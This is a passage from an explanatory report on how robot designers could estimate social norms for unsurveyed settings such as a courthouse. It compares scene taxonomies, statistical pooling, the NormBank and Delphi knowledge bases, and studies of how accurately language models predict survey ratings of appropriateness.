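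*Scene Classification in Indoor Environments for Robots using Context Based Word Embeddings* (2019) adapted Places365, the version of Places with 365 categories, for robots. It dropped outdoor scenes and merged categories it treated as practically identical, such as bedroom and dorm room, or pharmacy and drugstore. That left 156 scenes grouped under 8 environments, including home, school and shopping mall. Merging bedrooms with dorm rooms makes sense for recognising beds, but not necessarily for applying norms, since a robot vacuuming a dorm room may disturb someone's roommate. The grouping into environments also mixes kinds with parts, since a room in a school isn't a kind of school.

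In *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, Price instead started from norms. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour in a fixed set was in each of a fixed set of situations. Price correlated the ratings of each pair of situations across the behaviours, then used cluster analysis to group situations with similar patterns of ratings. This produced four clusters of situations, and the same procedure applied to behaviours produced four clusters of behaviours.

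Because correlation ignores overall strictness, a designer who borrows a cluster's average ratings may capture which behaviours are more acceptable than others but misjudge how strict the setting is. The correlations also include the behaviour effects, which every situation shares. Given the earlier estimates of interaction size in the American grid, two settings with unrelated interactions would still correlate at about 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting each behaviour's average before clustering would remove these shared effects and group settings by their interactions and strictness.

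*Situation cognition and coherence in personality* (Krahé, 1990) describes several other ways to classify situations. In 1979, Argyle and colleagues grouped situations by the rules that prevail in them, which also tracks norms directly. Other psychologists grouped them by the feelings or behaviour they tend to produce, which are less direct guides to norms.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Built to track norms? | What a designer needs to place a new setting |
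|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (1983) | How people name and describe scenes, including activities | Partly | Its ordinary name |
| *Places* | Words for places, for labelling images | No | A photograph or a name |
| Price's clusters (1974) | Appropriateness ratings | Yes | Ratings of at least some behaviours |
| Argyle and colleagues' classes (1979) | Rules of behaviour | Yes | Some of its rules |

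A designer can use a camera to place a courthouse in an image taxonomy, and *Places in the Wild* (2026), a recent photograph collection, even has a courthouse category. But that category wasn't designed to predict what people may do inside. Price's clusters were, but placing a courthouse in one requires ratings from the courthouse. The easiest solution is probably to collect a few ratings there, use them to choose a cluster, and predict the rest from that cluster.

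### Combining a few ratings with a class average

Suppose four people have rated a behaviour in the new setting. Their average alone is noisy, and the class average alone ignores them. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, combines the two:

estimate = (n/v × sample mean + 1/t × class mean) / (n/v + 1/t)

Here n is the number of raters, v is the variance between raters of the same setting, and t is the variance between the true averages of the settings in the class. Each source gets a weight equal to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The sample's weight grows with each additional rater, while the class's weight stays the same.

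Take a class mean of 3 on the 0–9 scale, v = 4 and t = 1. A v of 4 matches the standard deviation of about 2 points between raters in the American grid. If the people who rate the new setting average 6, then

- with no raters, the estimate is the class mean, 3
- with four raters, it is (1 × 6 + 1 × 3) / (1 + 1) = 4.5
- with sixteen raters, it is (4 × 6 + 1 × 3) / (4 + 1) = 5.4

The class mean carries as much weight as v/t raters, or four in this example. The estimate's standard error is one over the square root of the total weight, so it falls from 1 with no raters to 0.71 with four and 0.45 with sixteen. Without the class, a designer would need eight raters to reach 0.71. Knowing the class saves her four ratings per behaviour, or 148 for a column of 37 behaviours. This saving is large if she can collect only 148 ratings but modest if she can collect 1,480.

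The result depends heavily on t, which describes how much the class's members differ.

| Variance within the class (t) | Class is worth | No raters | 4 raters | 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (settings nearly alike) | 16 raters | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4 raters | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 (settings very different) | 1 rater | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The designer has to estimate t from the surveyed settings in the class. With only three settings, the estimate can easily be several times too large or too small. It's safer to estimate one t for a group of similar behaviours, such as all the loud ones, than a separate t for each.

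The formula also assumes that the setting belongs to the class. With t = 1 and sixteen raters, the sample mean should differ from the class mean by about √(1 + 4/16) = 1.1 points. A gap of 3 points, as in the example, would occur less than 1% of the time if ratings follow a normal distribution. The estimate of 5.4 may therefore average the raters' scores with the mean of the wrong class. The designer should also check the other behaviours, because a few large gaps will occur by chance in a column of 37. If there are many, she should move the setting to another class before pooling.

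### How wide can a class be?

A wide class contains more surveyed settings, so a designer can calculate its average more reliably. But if talking gets a 2 in a library and an 8 in a bar, the average for a class containing both is 5, which describes neither place. Krahé explains the same trade-off for categories of situations. The broadest categories are easy to tell apart, but their members have little in common, while members of the narrowest are alike but hard to distinguish from those of neighbouring categories. Cantor, Mischel and Schwartz (1982), whose work she describes, used three levels, for example "being in a social situation", "being at a party" and "being at a birthday party".

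A robot usually needs to know whether a behaviour is acceptable, so a class is too wide when its mean rating no longer helps with that decision. Suppose ratings below 4.5, the middle of the scale, count as unacceptable. If the settings' ratings are normally distributed around a class mean of 3, about 7% of them will be above 4.5 when t is 1, and about 23% when t is 4. If the class mean is 4.5, it predicts acceptability no better than a coin toss, however similar the settings are.

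How wide a class can be therefore depends on the behaviour. People object to fighting almost everywhere, so a norm against it can be attached to "any setting". A norm about talking on the phone probably needs a class as specific as "reading rooms". A sensible taxonomy would store each norm at the widest class where it still holds. Prohibitions would tend to belong to wider classes than prescriptions, since Malle and colleagues' respondents often listed the same prohibitions for different scenes.

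Designers can also decide in advance how much the members of a group may differ. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* grouped relationships by the norms people hold for them, using a method that measures the distance between two clusters by their two most dissimilar members. Stopping the merging at a chosen distance guarantees that no two members of a cluster differ by more than that amount. The analysis found four main clusters, one of which contained romantic partners and friends with benefits. It compared whole distributions of answers as well as averages, because the answers often weren't normally distributed. Comparing distributions would also be useful for settings, where a mean of 4.5 could come from general indifference or from two groups that disagree.

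These clusters describe roles, so a designer could use them alongside a taxonomy of places. In the community centre's kitchen, knowing that the robot is dealing with a volunteer and a supervisor may be more useful than knowing that the room is a kitchen.

### Defaults about people in care robots

Some robot designers have already planned systems with defaults and exceptions, though for cultures instead of places. The CARESSES project, a joint EU-Japan effort that started in 2017, set out to develop a robot for elderly people that adapts to their culture. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) explains that the robot begins with knowledge from experts in nursing across cultures. This includes national scores such as Hofstede's dimensions, which rate countries from 0 to 100 on six scales, for example on how much they favour individualism. The robot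 adds what it knows about the person's cultural group, makes preliminary assumptions and refines them as it interacts with the person.

One problem that *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) lists for its knowledge base is how to use national culture as a hint about someone's identity while allowing for individual differences, so that the robot doesn't stereotype people. Partial pooling would treat a person within a culture like a setting within a class, and her own answers should soon outweigh the national average.

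Nursing experts illustrated this with a scenario about a robot and Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to the UK at 20. The robot has stored information that Greek Cypriot culture is very similar to that of Greece, where people should respect hierarchy, so it asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria", a respectful form of address. She says yes, and the robot keeps the name. But it hugs her before it has asked her anything. She smiles and hugs it back, though a woman who left Cyprus 55 years ago might not have. An unwelcome hug is worse than an unwanted form of address, so if the robot can check only one default, it should check the hug.

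Bruno and colleagues also review experiments on robots that follow different cultures' norms. In one series, American and Chinese participants solved a task with optional suggestions from a robot, and the researchers measured trust, comfort, compliance and sense of control. Participants trusted the robot more when it followed their own culture's norms. In another experiment, Dutch participants met one robot customised for German culture and another for Japanese culture. The results gave preliminary support to the idea that people more readily accept a robot customised for a culture closer to their own.

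These experiments measured how people responded to a robot, not whether it had inferred the right norm. Someone may trust a robot that gets a third of its defaults wrong. The CARESSES design could test the robot's inferences more directly, because the robot asks people to confirm its guesses. Counting how often they say yes, for each default and each level of the hierarchy, would show which defaults to keep. People may agree out of politeness, so the robot should sometimes offer the alternative first.

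### One room, two classes

A community hall may host a yoga class in the morning, a blood drive at noon and a wedding in the evening. An image taxonomy will probably give it one label all day. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007), in *What Modifies the Expression of Personality Tendencies*, note that psychologists have no widely accepted taxonomy of situations. They asked 77 students to complete sentences such as "I'm most likely to be emotional when ___" and collected over 7,000 descriptions of situations. These fell into at least four domains: locations, the people one is with, activities, and experiences that happen to a person. The study was about personality, not norms, but it suggests that a taxonomy of places covers only one part of how people describe situations.

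Counting occasions instead of places makes the list much longer. The data set *Behavior Settings in the Midwest, 1963-1964* (Barker, 1999) lists 884 settings outside the family in the small town of Oskaloosa, Kansas, including banks, cemeteries, award ceremonies and cooking classes. Places365 has 365 categories for the whole world. The comparison is loose, since Barker's census counted individual settings and Places365 counts kinds. Still, a school gym that hosts a game and an award ceremony has one entry in an image collection but needs two sets of norms.

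A setting can belong to two classes in different ways, and a designer has to treat each way differently. A lounge that serves coffee may be somewhat like a café and somewhat like a living room. In the prototype theory that Krahé describes, a thing can belong to a category to a greater or lesser degree, so a weighted average of the two class means is reasonable for the lounge. If the mean rating for putting one's feet on the furniture is 2 in cafés and 7 in living rooms, equal weights give 4.5.

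A hospital café is both a café and part of a hospital. If hospitals forbid strong perfume because some patients react badly to it, wearing it in the hospital's café is just as unacceptable, even though other cafés allow it. When two classes have separate reasons for their norms, the robot should follow the stricter norm. This rule works for prohibitions, but two requirements can conflict directly, and a taxonomy can't resolve the conflict unless someone has stored an exception.

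A chapel that holds a service at ten and a concert at eight belongs to a different class during each event. If clapping is rated 2 at services and 8 at concerts, an average of 5 is wrong for both. The robot needs to know which event is going on, which it might learn from a calendar, a programme on the seats or the person at the door. Classing the building as a chapel can still supply norms that hold all day, such as not blocking the aisle.

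## Can a commonsense knowledge base supply missing norms?

A taxonomy can handle an exception only if someone has stored it. A knowledge base may hold hundreds of thousands of statements, and if one covers courthouses, a robot there can follow a norm that no survey supplied.

The simplest query names a setting and a behaviour, such as "courthouse" and "talk on the phone", and returns every statement that matches both. Often nothing will match. Sometimes a match will have conditions that the robot has to check. For instance, phoning may be fine in the lobby unless a hearing is about to start. To avoid depending on exact matches, a designer can train a language model on all the statements. The model will produce an answer for any setting, but the answer won't show whether the base contains fifty relevant statements or none.

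### Facts about the world and rules of conduct

ConceptNet and ATOMIC are general commonsense knowledge bases. ConceptNet links common words and phrases by relations, for example that a library is a place. ATOMIC consists of if-then statements about everyday events, including what someone probably wants or feels after receiving a compliment. A robot could use ConceptNet to find surveyed settings of the same kind as a courthouse, and ATOMIC to guess why people waiting for a verdict might not want company. But both bases mostly record what is typical, which isn't always a norm. For example, most people in a courthouse carry a phone, though nobody requires them to.

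Other knowledge bases state rules of conduct directly. An early example, *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), covers 104,000 everyday situations, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). The situations come from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, one where people ask whether they behaved badly), a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them. Each rule joins a judgment, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am".

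The rules have no separate field for place. If the place matters, it appears only in the rule's wording, so a designer looking for courthouse norms has to search for the word "courthouse". Such norms are probably rare because of the choice of sources. People write to advice columns about relatives, partners and neighbours, and have less reason to write about how to behave in a public building.

It is also hard to tell how many people share each rule. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses the 400 rules, 100 from each source, that 50 people each labelled. Fifty raters is more than the 40 per cell in the American grid, but 400 rules are only 0.14% of the collection. The public data also omit the annotators' gender, age and income, which the 2025 researchers had to request from the creators.

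### One behaviour under three sets of conditions

*NormBank* makes the conditions part of the norm. Ziems and colleagues took their scheme from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. Each norm has a setting, a behaviour, one of three labels (expected, okay or unexpected) and a list of constraints, meaning the conditions under which the label holds. A constraint can concern

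- the environment, such as noise, crowding, the country, a holiday, or whether the place is sacred
- a person's role, such as waiter or customer
- a person's attributes, such as age, religion or diet
- what else the person is doing at the time

The base contains 155,423 norms with an average of 2.63 constraints each, and about 63,000 different constraints.

Dancing can have any of the three labels. The examples below follow those that Ziems and colleagues describe.

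| Constraints | Label for dancing |
|---|---|
| The person's role is professional dancer | Expected |
| The place is a hospital waiting room, and the person is a young child | Okay |
| The place is a hospital, and the person is an adult visiting a dying relative | Unexpected |

The last two rows both concern hospitals, so a grid with one rating for dancing in hospitals would be wrong about at least one of them.

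Annotators join constraints with AND and OR. In one entry, for example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or is a patient and is checking in. A patient who spits into the basin after a filling meets neither condition, so the robot needs another entry to judge that case.

Reasoning about norms is non-monotonic, meaning a new fact can cancel a conclusion that followed from the old ones. Ziems and colleagues point out that it's typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. An additive model would miss this interaction.

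The three labels fit a robot's needs less well than the constraints do. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people think very likely, and "unexpected" covers both taboos and things that are merely unlikely. In one entry, growing tomatoes in a garden is unexpected if the weather is freezing and the person has no greenhouse. That would be impractical, but it wouldn't offend anyone. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm separates what people demand from how often they do it, and a designer who wants prohibitions from NormBank would have to use that distinction to separate the taboo behaviours from the unlikely ones.

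### Who wrote the norms

GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, supplied much of the raw material. It generated 928 different roles from phrases such as "some roles at a casino". The researchers also prompted it for things one would do, or never do, in each setting. This produced an average of 776.5 behaviours per setting, which they filtered down to 112.6.

Human annotators then wrote the norms by describing, for each pair of setting and behaviour, when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They could pick constraints from menus or type their own, and about 31% of the constraints have a value that wasn't on the menus. The model therefore strongly influenced which behaviours the base covers, but had much less influence on the conditions.

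The settings come from ConceptNet and from the scene labels of MovieGraphs, a data set about film clips. The paper's counts are inconsistent, with 129 distinct settings but also 80 from ConceptNet and another 255 from MovieGraphs. Film scenes are an odd sample of the places a robot might work, and the knowledge base has norms for settings such as a limousine and a darkroom. Shops are probably well covered, because customer and cashier are the only roles common enough to have their own labels in the paper's chart of constraints.

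The annotators were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All spoke English and lived in the United States in 2022. To qualify, they had to answer at least five of six test questions correctly and then complete three good practice tasks. One test question was whether carrying a gun can be expected on an airplane (it can, presumably for an air marshal). The researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 practice tasks and later audited three samples of 250 annotations. They also paid a bonus for every constraint, which encourages detail but may encourage constraints that make no difference.

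This is a careful procedure, but when evaluators looked at a sample of the finished norms, a majority judged only 55% of them correct. Some of the disagreement arose because evaluators didn't know the customs. One annotator wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. A majority of Americans may be a poor judge of that entry, and a survey of Americans would have the same problem.

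Even a correct entry holds less information than a survey mean. A cell in the American grid combines about 40 ratings, so a designer can calculate its standard error and see how much people disagree. A NormBank entry is typically one person's account of when a behaviour is acceptable. Approval by a small panel adds little information. If 40% of people would accept a statement, a majority of three evaluators would approve it 35% of the time, compared with only about 7% for a majority of 40.

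### Predicting labels for new pairs

Ziems and colleagues tested whether language models could extend the knowledge base. They trained three models, all small by current standards, on 80% of the norms, then tested them on norms whose pairs of setting and behaviour hadn't appeared in training. The models had to predict each norm's label from its setting, behaviour and constraints. RoBERTa was right 75.4% of the time, BERT 74.6% and ALBERT 71.0%.

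The researchers hid individual pairs of a behaviour and a setting instead of whole settings. If singing in a library is in the test data, the model has typically trained on about 90 other behaviours in libraries, so 75.4% is probably an optimistic estimate for an unsurveyed setting.

The labels are also uncertain. If evaluators reject 45% of the norms, a model can match an annotator's label and still be wrong. With 55% of the norms accepted and 75.4% of the model's answers matching the labels, its accuracy against a majority of people could be as low as 30%, if all its mismatches were on norms that evaluators accept, or as high as 80%, if every mismatch corrected a bad label. Having a panel of raters judge the model's answers would measure this accuracy directly.

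In a second experiment, the models received a setting, a behaviour and a label, and had to write constraints that would make the label true. Designers need something close to this for a new setting, because it gives them conditions that a robot can check. Evaluators then judged the constraints.

| Source of the constraints | Correct | Constraints could all hold at once |
|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on NormBank (best setting) | 46% | 100% |
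| GPT-3 (davinci-003), shown seven examples | 61.1% | 95% |
| Human annotators | 55% | 82.5% |

GPT-3 did better than the people whose work it was imitating. Ziems and colleagues suspect this is because its answers are more conventional, and evaluators agree more easily with conventional norms than with norms about unusual cases. GPT-3 also made strange mistakes, such as explaining that drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected for people who aren't the coach and aren't hydrating in warm weather, while BART wrote that it's unexpected for athletes who are playing.

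The transfer experiments in *NormBank* test transfer to other tasks, not other settings. The researchers trained RoBERTa on one data set and then on a target benchmark to see whether the first round of training helped. Anecdotes and Dilemmas test moral judgment, Social IQa tests reasoning about motives and feelings, and CosmosQA tests reasoning about causes and effects. The figures are percentages of correct answers, taken from the published version of the paper.

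| First trained on | Anecdotes | Dilemmas | Social IQa | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 68.3 | 64.3 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| CosmosQA | 68.3 | 67.4 | 64.1 | – |
| Social IQa | 68.0 | 70.9 | – | 63.5 |
| NormBank | 68.7 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 61.2 |

The largest gain is 6.8 points on Dilemmas. Training on Social IQa, which doesn't label behaviours as expected or unexpected, gives nearly all of that gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from practice with social situations of any kind. These results give a designer little reason to think that NormBank's norms would help in a courthouse.

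### Delphi and its critics

Jiang and colleagues trained a model, Delphi, to judge almost any action a person can describe. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, is separate from NormBank and contains 1.7 million examples, about 87% of them from Social Chemistry 101. The examples represent far fewer than 1.7 million independent judgments, because the researchers rephrased actions as questions, combined them with situations and reversed rules to create statements for the model to reject.

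Delphi was right 92.8% of the time on examples it hadn't seen. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when the researchers showed it thirty examples and had people judge its answers. Comparing Delphi with GPT-3's other result, 60.2%, overstates Delphi's advantage, because that figure averages two automatic scores for GPT-3 without any example judgments, while Delphi's averages two tests in which people judged its written answers. The unseen examples came from the same collections as the training data, so the results only measure accuracy on new cases from familiar sources.

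Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 cases by starting from a simple action and changing its context. Delphi got 88.7% right and the better version of GPT-3 got 75.4%. In one series, Delphi called speaking loudly in a library rude, but okay if the library is no longer in use or is on fire, and rude again if the speaker lied about the fire. A robot needs to make this kind of adjustment, but in these cases a researcher had to mention each relevant fact. A robot in a real library would have to notice by itself that the building is disused.

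In another experiment, they trained a smaller model only on actions described without context, about 7% of their data, and compared it with a model trained on a random 1% that included actions with context. The second model did better. A survey designer with a limited budget might therefore learn more by asking about fewer behaviours under varied conditions than by asking about many behaviours with no conditions.

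In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's method needs a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgment, and that it's unclear how anyone could tell whether a sample is representative. They also object that the data mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" is "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but not a moral judgment. Similarly, "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require.

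The second objection matters for robots, because a robot that treats "it's bad" as a prohibition might take the soy milk away from a guest when a warning would have been enough. Ziems and colleagues add a related criticism, that systems like Delphi judge behaviour without its context and tend to assume the most typical one. Delphi treated breathing heavily and asking people about their sex lives as inappropriate, though athletes do the first and doctors do the second at routine checkups.

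In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is meant to describe people's moral judgments, and that they don't endorse those judgments or tell anyone how to act. They compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments and look for shared patterns. They accept that crowd workers share prejudices, and think a good system would also need top-down moral principles, as Rawls later argued.

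One test for prejudice in Delphi combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the sentences overall, but with 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced the overall failure rate to 0.2%, so part of the problem was that Delphi treated the sentences as claims about how the world is.

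The reply is a reasonable defence against the charge of preaching, and a robot's designer wants a description of what people expect anyway. But it doesn't answer the sampling objection, because any such description reflects the expectations of particular people. Delphi's answers about a courthouse would reflect crowd workers' judgments of stories from Reddit and Dear Abby, and the people in the courthouse may expect something else.

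Both projects mainly compared their systems with GPT-3, which is now several generations old. A designer in 2026 would compare any knowledge base with a current model asked directly for ratings. Delphi outperformed GPT-3, but that is not evidence that training on a norm base would improve a current model.

### Looking norms up at run time

A knowledge base can still be useful if a program consults it while the robot is working. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the program describes the scene in words, finds the most similar statements in the base, and gives them to a language model together with the question. The designer can see which statements the model received, correct bad ones, and add new ones as norms change, without retraining the model. Ziems and colleagues mention that a long list of constraints may not fit into a language model's input, and retrieval addresses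 this by passing on only the statements that seem relevant.

However, the program has to decide what counts as similar, the same problem a designer faces when borrowing norms from other settings. A search for "court" may return rules about tennis. A better search may return rules about police stations, where people also deal with the law but for different reasons. The model may then give these statements too much weight because they are the only evidence it has.

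Many conditions are also hard for a robot to check. People's attributes make up 36% of NormBank's constraints, and about 24% of its norms involve an identity attribute such as religion, sexuality, age or social class. A robot can see that a room is crowded but not whether smoke bothers someone, and it would do better not to guess at a person's religion. It can use such norms only if the person has told it the relevant attribute, or if it picks a behaviour that is acceptable either way.

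NormBank's list of constraint types may transfer better than its norms. About 94% of the constraints annotators used fit the researchers' categories, so the categories seem to cover most of the conditions people think of, although the menus made those categories the easiest to choose. A designer could use the list to decide what a robot should find out when it arrives at a courthouse: whether a hearing is in progress, who is staff and who is a visitor, how quiet the room is, and whether the occasion is formal.

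Researchers could test whether retrieval from a commonsense knowledge base improves predictions for a setting the base doesn't cover. They would remove every statement about libraries from the knowledge base, have a language model predict the ratings for a library with and without retrieved statements, and compare both sets of predictions with the ratings people gave. They should also test the model with randomly chosen statements, since any examples might teach it how people use the scale.

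## How well do language models predict norms in unsurveyed settings?

A designer can also skip the knowledge base and ask a language model how Americans would rate talking on the phone in a courthouse corridor. The model will give a rating for any behaviour in any setting, even if no one has rated a similar place or written down a rule for it. Researchers have tested how close these ratings come to survey results by asking models about settings that people had already rated.

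### Four models on the American grid

Strimling and colleagues had four models estimate all 555 cells of the American grid, which 555 US participants had rated in January 2023. They asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a behaviour in a situation from 0 to 9, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without comment. They also explained that "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus. They queried each model five times per cell and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025.

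The researchers' main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's estimate and the mean rating. They computed the same figure for each participant, using the distance between that person's ratings and the group's means. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also scored the models on rounded estimates.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Error after rounding | Participants with a larger error | Participants with a larger error, after rounding |
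|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The models' estimates also explained most of the variance in the mean ratings, from 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% for GPT-4.5 and 91% for GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest correlation but a larger average error than GPT-4.5, so it was better at ordering the pairs from least to most appropriate but worse at placing them on the scale. A robot that compares each rating with a fixed threshold needs both abilities.

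These errors are smaller than simpler methods should achieve. Predicting ratings from each behaviour's average and the setting's exact strictness should give a root-mean-square error of about 1.3 to 2 points on this grid, or a mean absolute error of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 if the errors are normally distributed. All four models did better without being given each setting's strictness, so they must have captured a good part of the interaction between behaviour and setting. Because the prompt contained no ratings, all 15 settings were held out at once, provided the answers weren't in the models' training text.

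### Is it hard to beat every participant?

GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating with a smaller error than any of the 555 participants, but the participants were rating how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour, not predicting the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that the comparison is still fair. They say that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, so the participants were estimating the same thing as the models.

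That is probably true in part, but it doesn't make the comparison valid. Individual ratings in this grid have a standard deviation of about 2 points around their cell's mean. A participant who knew every cell's mean but answered with her own opinion, which differed from the mean by the usual amount, would have a mean absolute error of about 1.6. If she answered with the mean instead, rounded to a whole number, her error would be about 0.25. The instructions alone could therefore determine whether the same person does far worse or far better than GPT-4.5.

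*LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a researcher's blog post about the study, argues nearly the opposite, that the test favours people because their answers define the right ones. This is true of people as a group, but each participant contributes only about a fortieth of a cell's mean.

The same research group later gave people and models the same task. For *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), they asked 320 people to estimate the average American rating and compared them with six models on the same 555 pairs. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked about a population average. So the models do outperform a typical individual, although the earlier difference in tasks probably inflated the original percentages.

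This doesn't help a robot's designer much, since she wouldn't base its norms on one passer-by's opinion. She needs to know how many points the model's predictions are off by, and whether the error would be the same in a courthouse.

According to the blog post, a model can also predict a norm correctly without tending to follow it. This is less serious if a robot's planner uses the model only for ratings, because the planner sets how much weight each norm gets. It is more serious if the model also chooses the robot's actions.

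### What the average error hides

Strimling and colleagues examined the pairs where GPT-4.5 was furthest from the survey, and how the other models did on the same pairs. Each estimate below is the human mean plus the model's reported error.

| Pair | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
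| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated that people disapprove of reading in class, which is one of the most acceptable behaviours in the grid. A robot that relied on either model might interrupt a student to stop her reading. The average error can be below 0.9 even with a few such reversals, and a designer can't tell from the average which cells they are in.

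The researchers suggest that the models interpreted reading in church as reading alone during a service, while participants thought of hymns, prayers or scripture. GPT-5 made the opposite error, which fits the idea that the phrase is ambiguous. The mean human rating may combine ratings from people who imagined a hymn book and people who imagined a novel. A robot in a church can see which book a person is holding, so it could ask the model a more precise question than the one in the survey.

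The researchers suggest that models misjudge mumbling in a cinema because the word sounds negative, although speaking under one's breath is the considerate way to talk there. They suspect that models misjudge kissing because films and books overemphasise romance in cinemas and include little about the people it bothers. They call both explanations speculative. Both concern bystanders, whose reactions matter most for norms about inconsiderate behaviour. A model could easily make similar mistakes about a courthouse if most of its information came from courtroom dramas.

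Some large errors appear in only one model. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while the human mean was 7.72 and the other three models were within 1.2 points of it. The low rating may reflect an assumption that nobody else was in the room.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

All four models rated kissing at the movies between 6.11 and 7.53, at least 1.5 points too high in every case. A designer without survey data might mistake their agreement for evidence that the ratings were accurate.

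Strimling and colleagues measured how much the models' errors agree. They calculated each model's signed error (its estimate minus the human mean) on each of the 555 pairs, then correlated these errors between models. The correlations averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.29 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one model overestimates a behaviour's appropriateness, the others tend to as well.

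Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula that converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With four models and ρ = 0.49, the result is 1.6, so the four together are less informative than two models with uncorrelated errors. If the four models' errors are about equally large, averaging their estimates should reduce the root-mean-square error by about 21%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. With the same correlation, the total reduction would be at most 30%, however many models were averaged.

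Part of the correlation comes from the survey. If the 40 people who rated a cell happened to be stricter than Americans generally, every model will seem to overestimate that cell. Given the survey's standard error of 0.32, this accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.49. But the correlation leaves out any error that a group of models makes equally on all pairs, such as being half a point too strict, and agreement among the models wouldn't reveal that error either.

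Language models also commonly share errors on questions that aren't about norms. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models also had more similar errors. In a 2026 test by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two texts was better. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

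Taking a majority vote across models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select it.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Their estimates for reading in church range from 2.35 to 8.05, so either at least one model is badly wrong or the question is ambiguous. A designer can spend her survey budget on cases like this, but she should also reserve some ratings for cases where the models agree, because they can agree on a wrong estimate, as they do for mumbling at the movies.

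### Adding people to models

Averaging estimates helps much more when their errors are unrelated. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports that the six models' errors were similar across repeated runs and across models, so combining their estimates improved accuracy little. The 320 people made much larger errors individually, but their errors differed from person to person, so combining their estimates improved accuracy greatly. Groups that combined people and models did much better than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) had earlier looked for the same effect in neuroscience, asking whether people who predict study results less accurately than language models can still improve a joint team.

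However, asking many people to estimate an average comes close to running a survey. Combining a few people's ratings with a model's estimate is more useful for an unsurveyed setting. Partial pooling, which combines a few ratings with a class average, can do this with the model's estimate in place of the class average. If GPT-4.5's errors on the American grid follow a normal distribution, their variance is about 0.6 after removing the survey's sampling noise. The variance between raters is about 4, so the model's estimate for a cell is about as precise as the average of 4/0.6, or between six and seven, raters.

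Combining the model's prediction with four people's ratings of a behaviour in the courthouse would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the four people alone and 0.8 for the model alone. The model is probably worth somewhat fewer raters than these figures imply, because misses as large as the 4.70 points for waving would almost never occur if its errors were normally distributed. If its typical error in a courthouse is twice as large as on the American grid, it is worth fewer than two raters.

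### Ninety societies

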